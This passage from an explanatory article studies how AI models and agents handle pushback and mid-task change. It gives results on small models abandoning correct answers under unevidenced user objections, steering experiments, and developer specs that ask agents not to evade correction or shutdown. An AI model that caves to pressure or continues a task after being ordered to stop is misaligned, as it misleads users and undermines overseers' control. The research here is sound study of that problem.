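| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, school science | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

With room to reason, Qwen3-4B corrected far more wrong answers, and the challenge improved its accuracy. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers dropped, accuracy changes by

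(1 − a)c − ak

A challenge therefore helps only if the model's starting accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k). For OLMo-2-7B on school science, that limit is 74.2 per cent, and the model started at 76.6 per cent. Its small loss of accuracy could be due to chance, but the formula shows why challenging a model that is usually right can do harm.

Lee also tried to make Qwen3-4B firmer by altering its internal activations. When the model had to answer without reasoning, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1 per cent to zero at the strongest setting, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. Training a model only to resist pressure could have a similar effect. Lee tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

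Models may respond too little to new facts and too much to objections, although the experiments that suggest this used different models and tasks. In Laban and colleagues' conversations, models kept wrong assumptions when the user supplied new facts but never told them that they had made a mistake. In the pressure experiments, models dropped right answers when the user objected without sound evidence. *SPINE* (2026), which applies pressure over many turns, found that models gave way more easily on false factual claims than on unethical requests. It also found that the models that resisted best were more likely to return to the correct position after partly giving way.

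### What developers ask for

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that it is better to raise concerns before starting a task than to abandon it midway. An agent that stops six hours into the migration leaves the shop closed, whereas objecting at the start would have left it with a working database.

An agent should stop partway through a task, however, if continuing would do more harm than stopping. If it learns only in the sixth hour of a database migration that the new database loses payment records, it should not finish the migration just because it has started. The agent can pause before the next irreversible step, tell the user what state the work is in, and offer to restore the old database.

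OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also covers uncertainty during a task. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while controlling real-world side effects. In an earlier version of the spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions and to ask questions where appropriate. The October 2026 version also asks models to make errors and risks visible and not to evade correction or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Under that rule, an agent ordered to stop the migration can warn that the shop will stay closed, but it should not continue the migration.

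Agents differ widely in when they refer a decision to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini had implicit thresholds for doing so that were 38 percentage points apart, and that a model's size did not predict its threshold. Models made nearly optimal decisions when they were told the penalties for errors and for human review and given more time to reason. The tests used yes-or-no predictions with known penalties, whereas an agent halfway through a migration has several options and may have to estimate the consequences of each.

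There is little direct evidence on how agents handle a half-finished task. The travellers in Yuan and colleagues' study had not yet set out, and moral dilemmas and quiz questions cannot be left half-finished. A direct test could interrupt the same migration after two, five and eight hours, with news of either a better design or lost payment records, and score the state in which the agent leaves the database. Given the figures in the example, a good agent would switch to the better design at two hours but finish the original migration at five or eight. If the new database was losing records, it would refuse to finish at any point.
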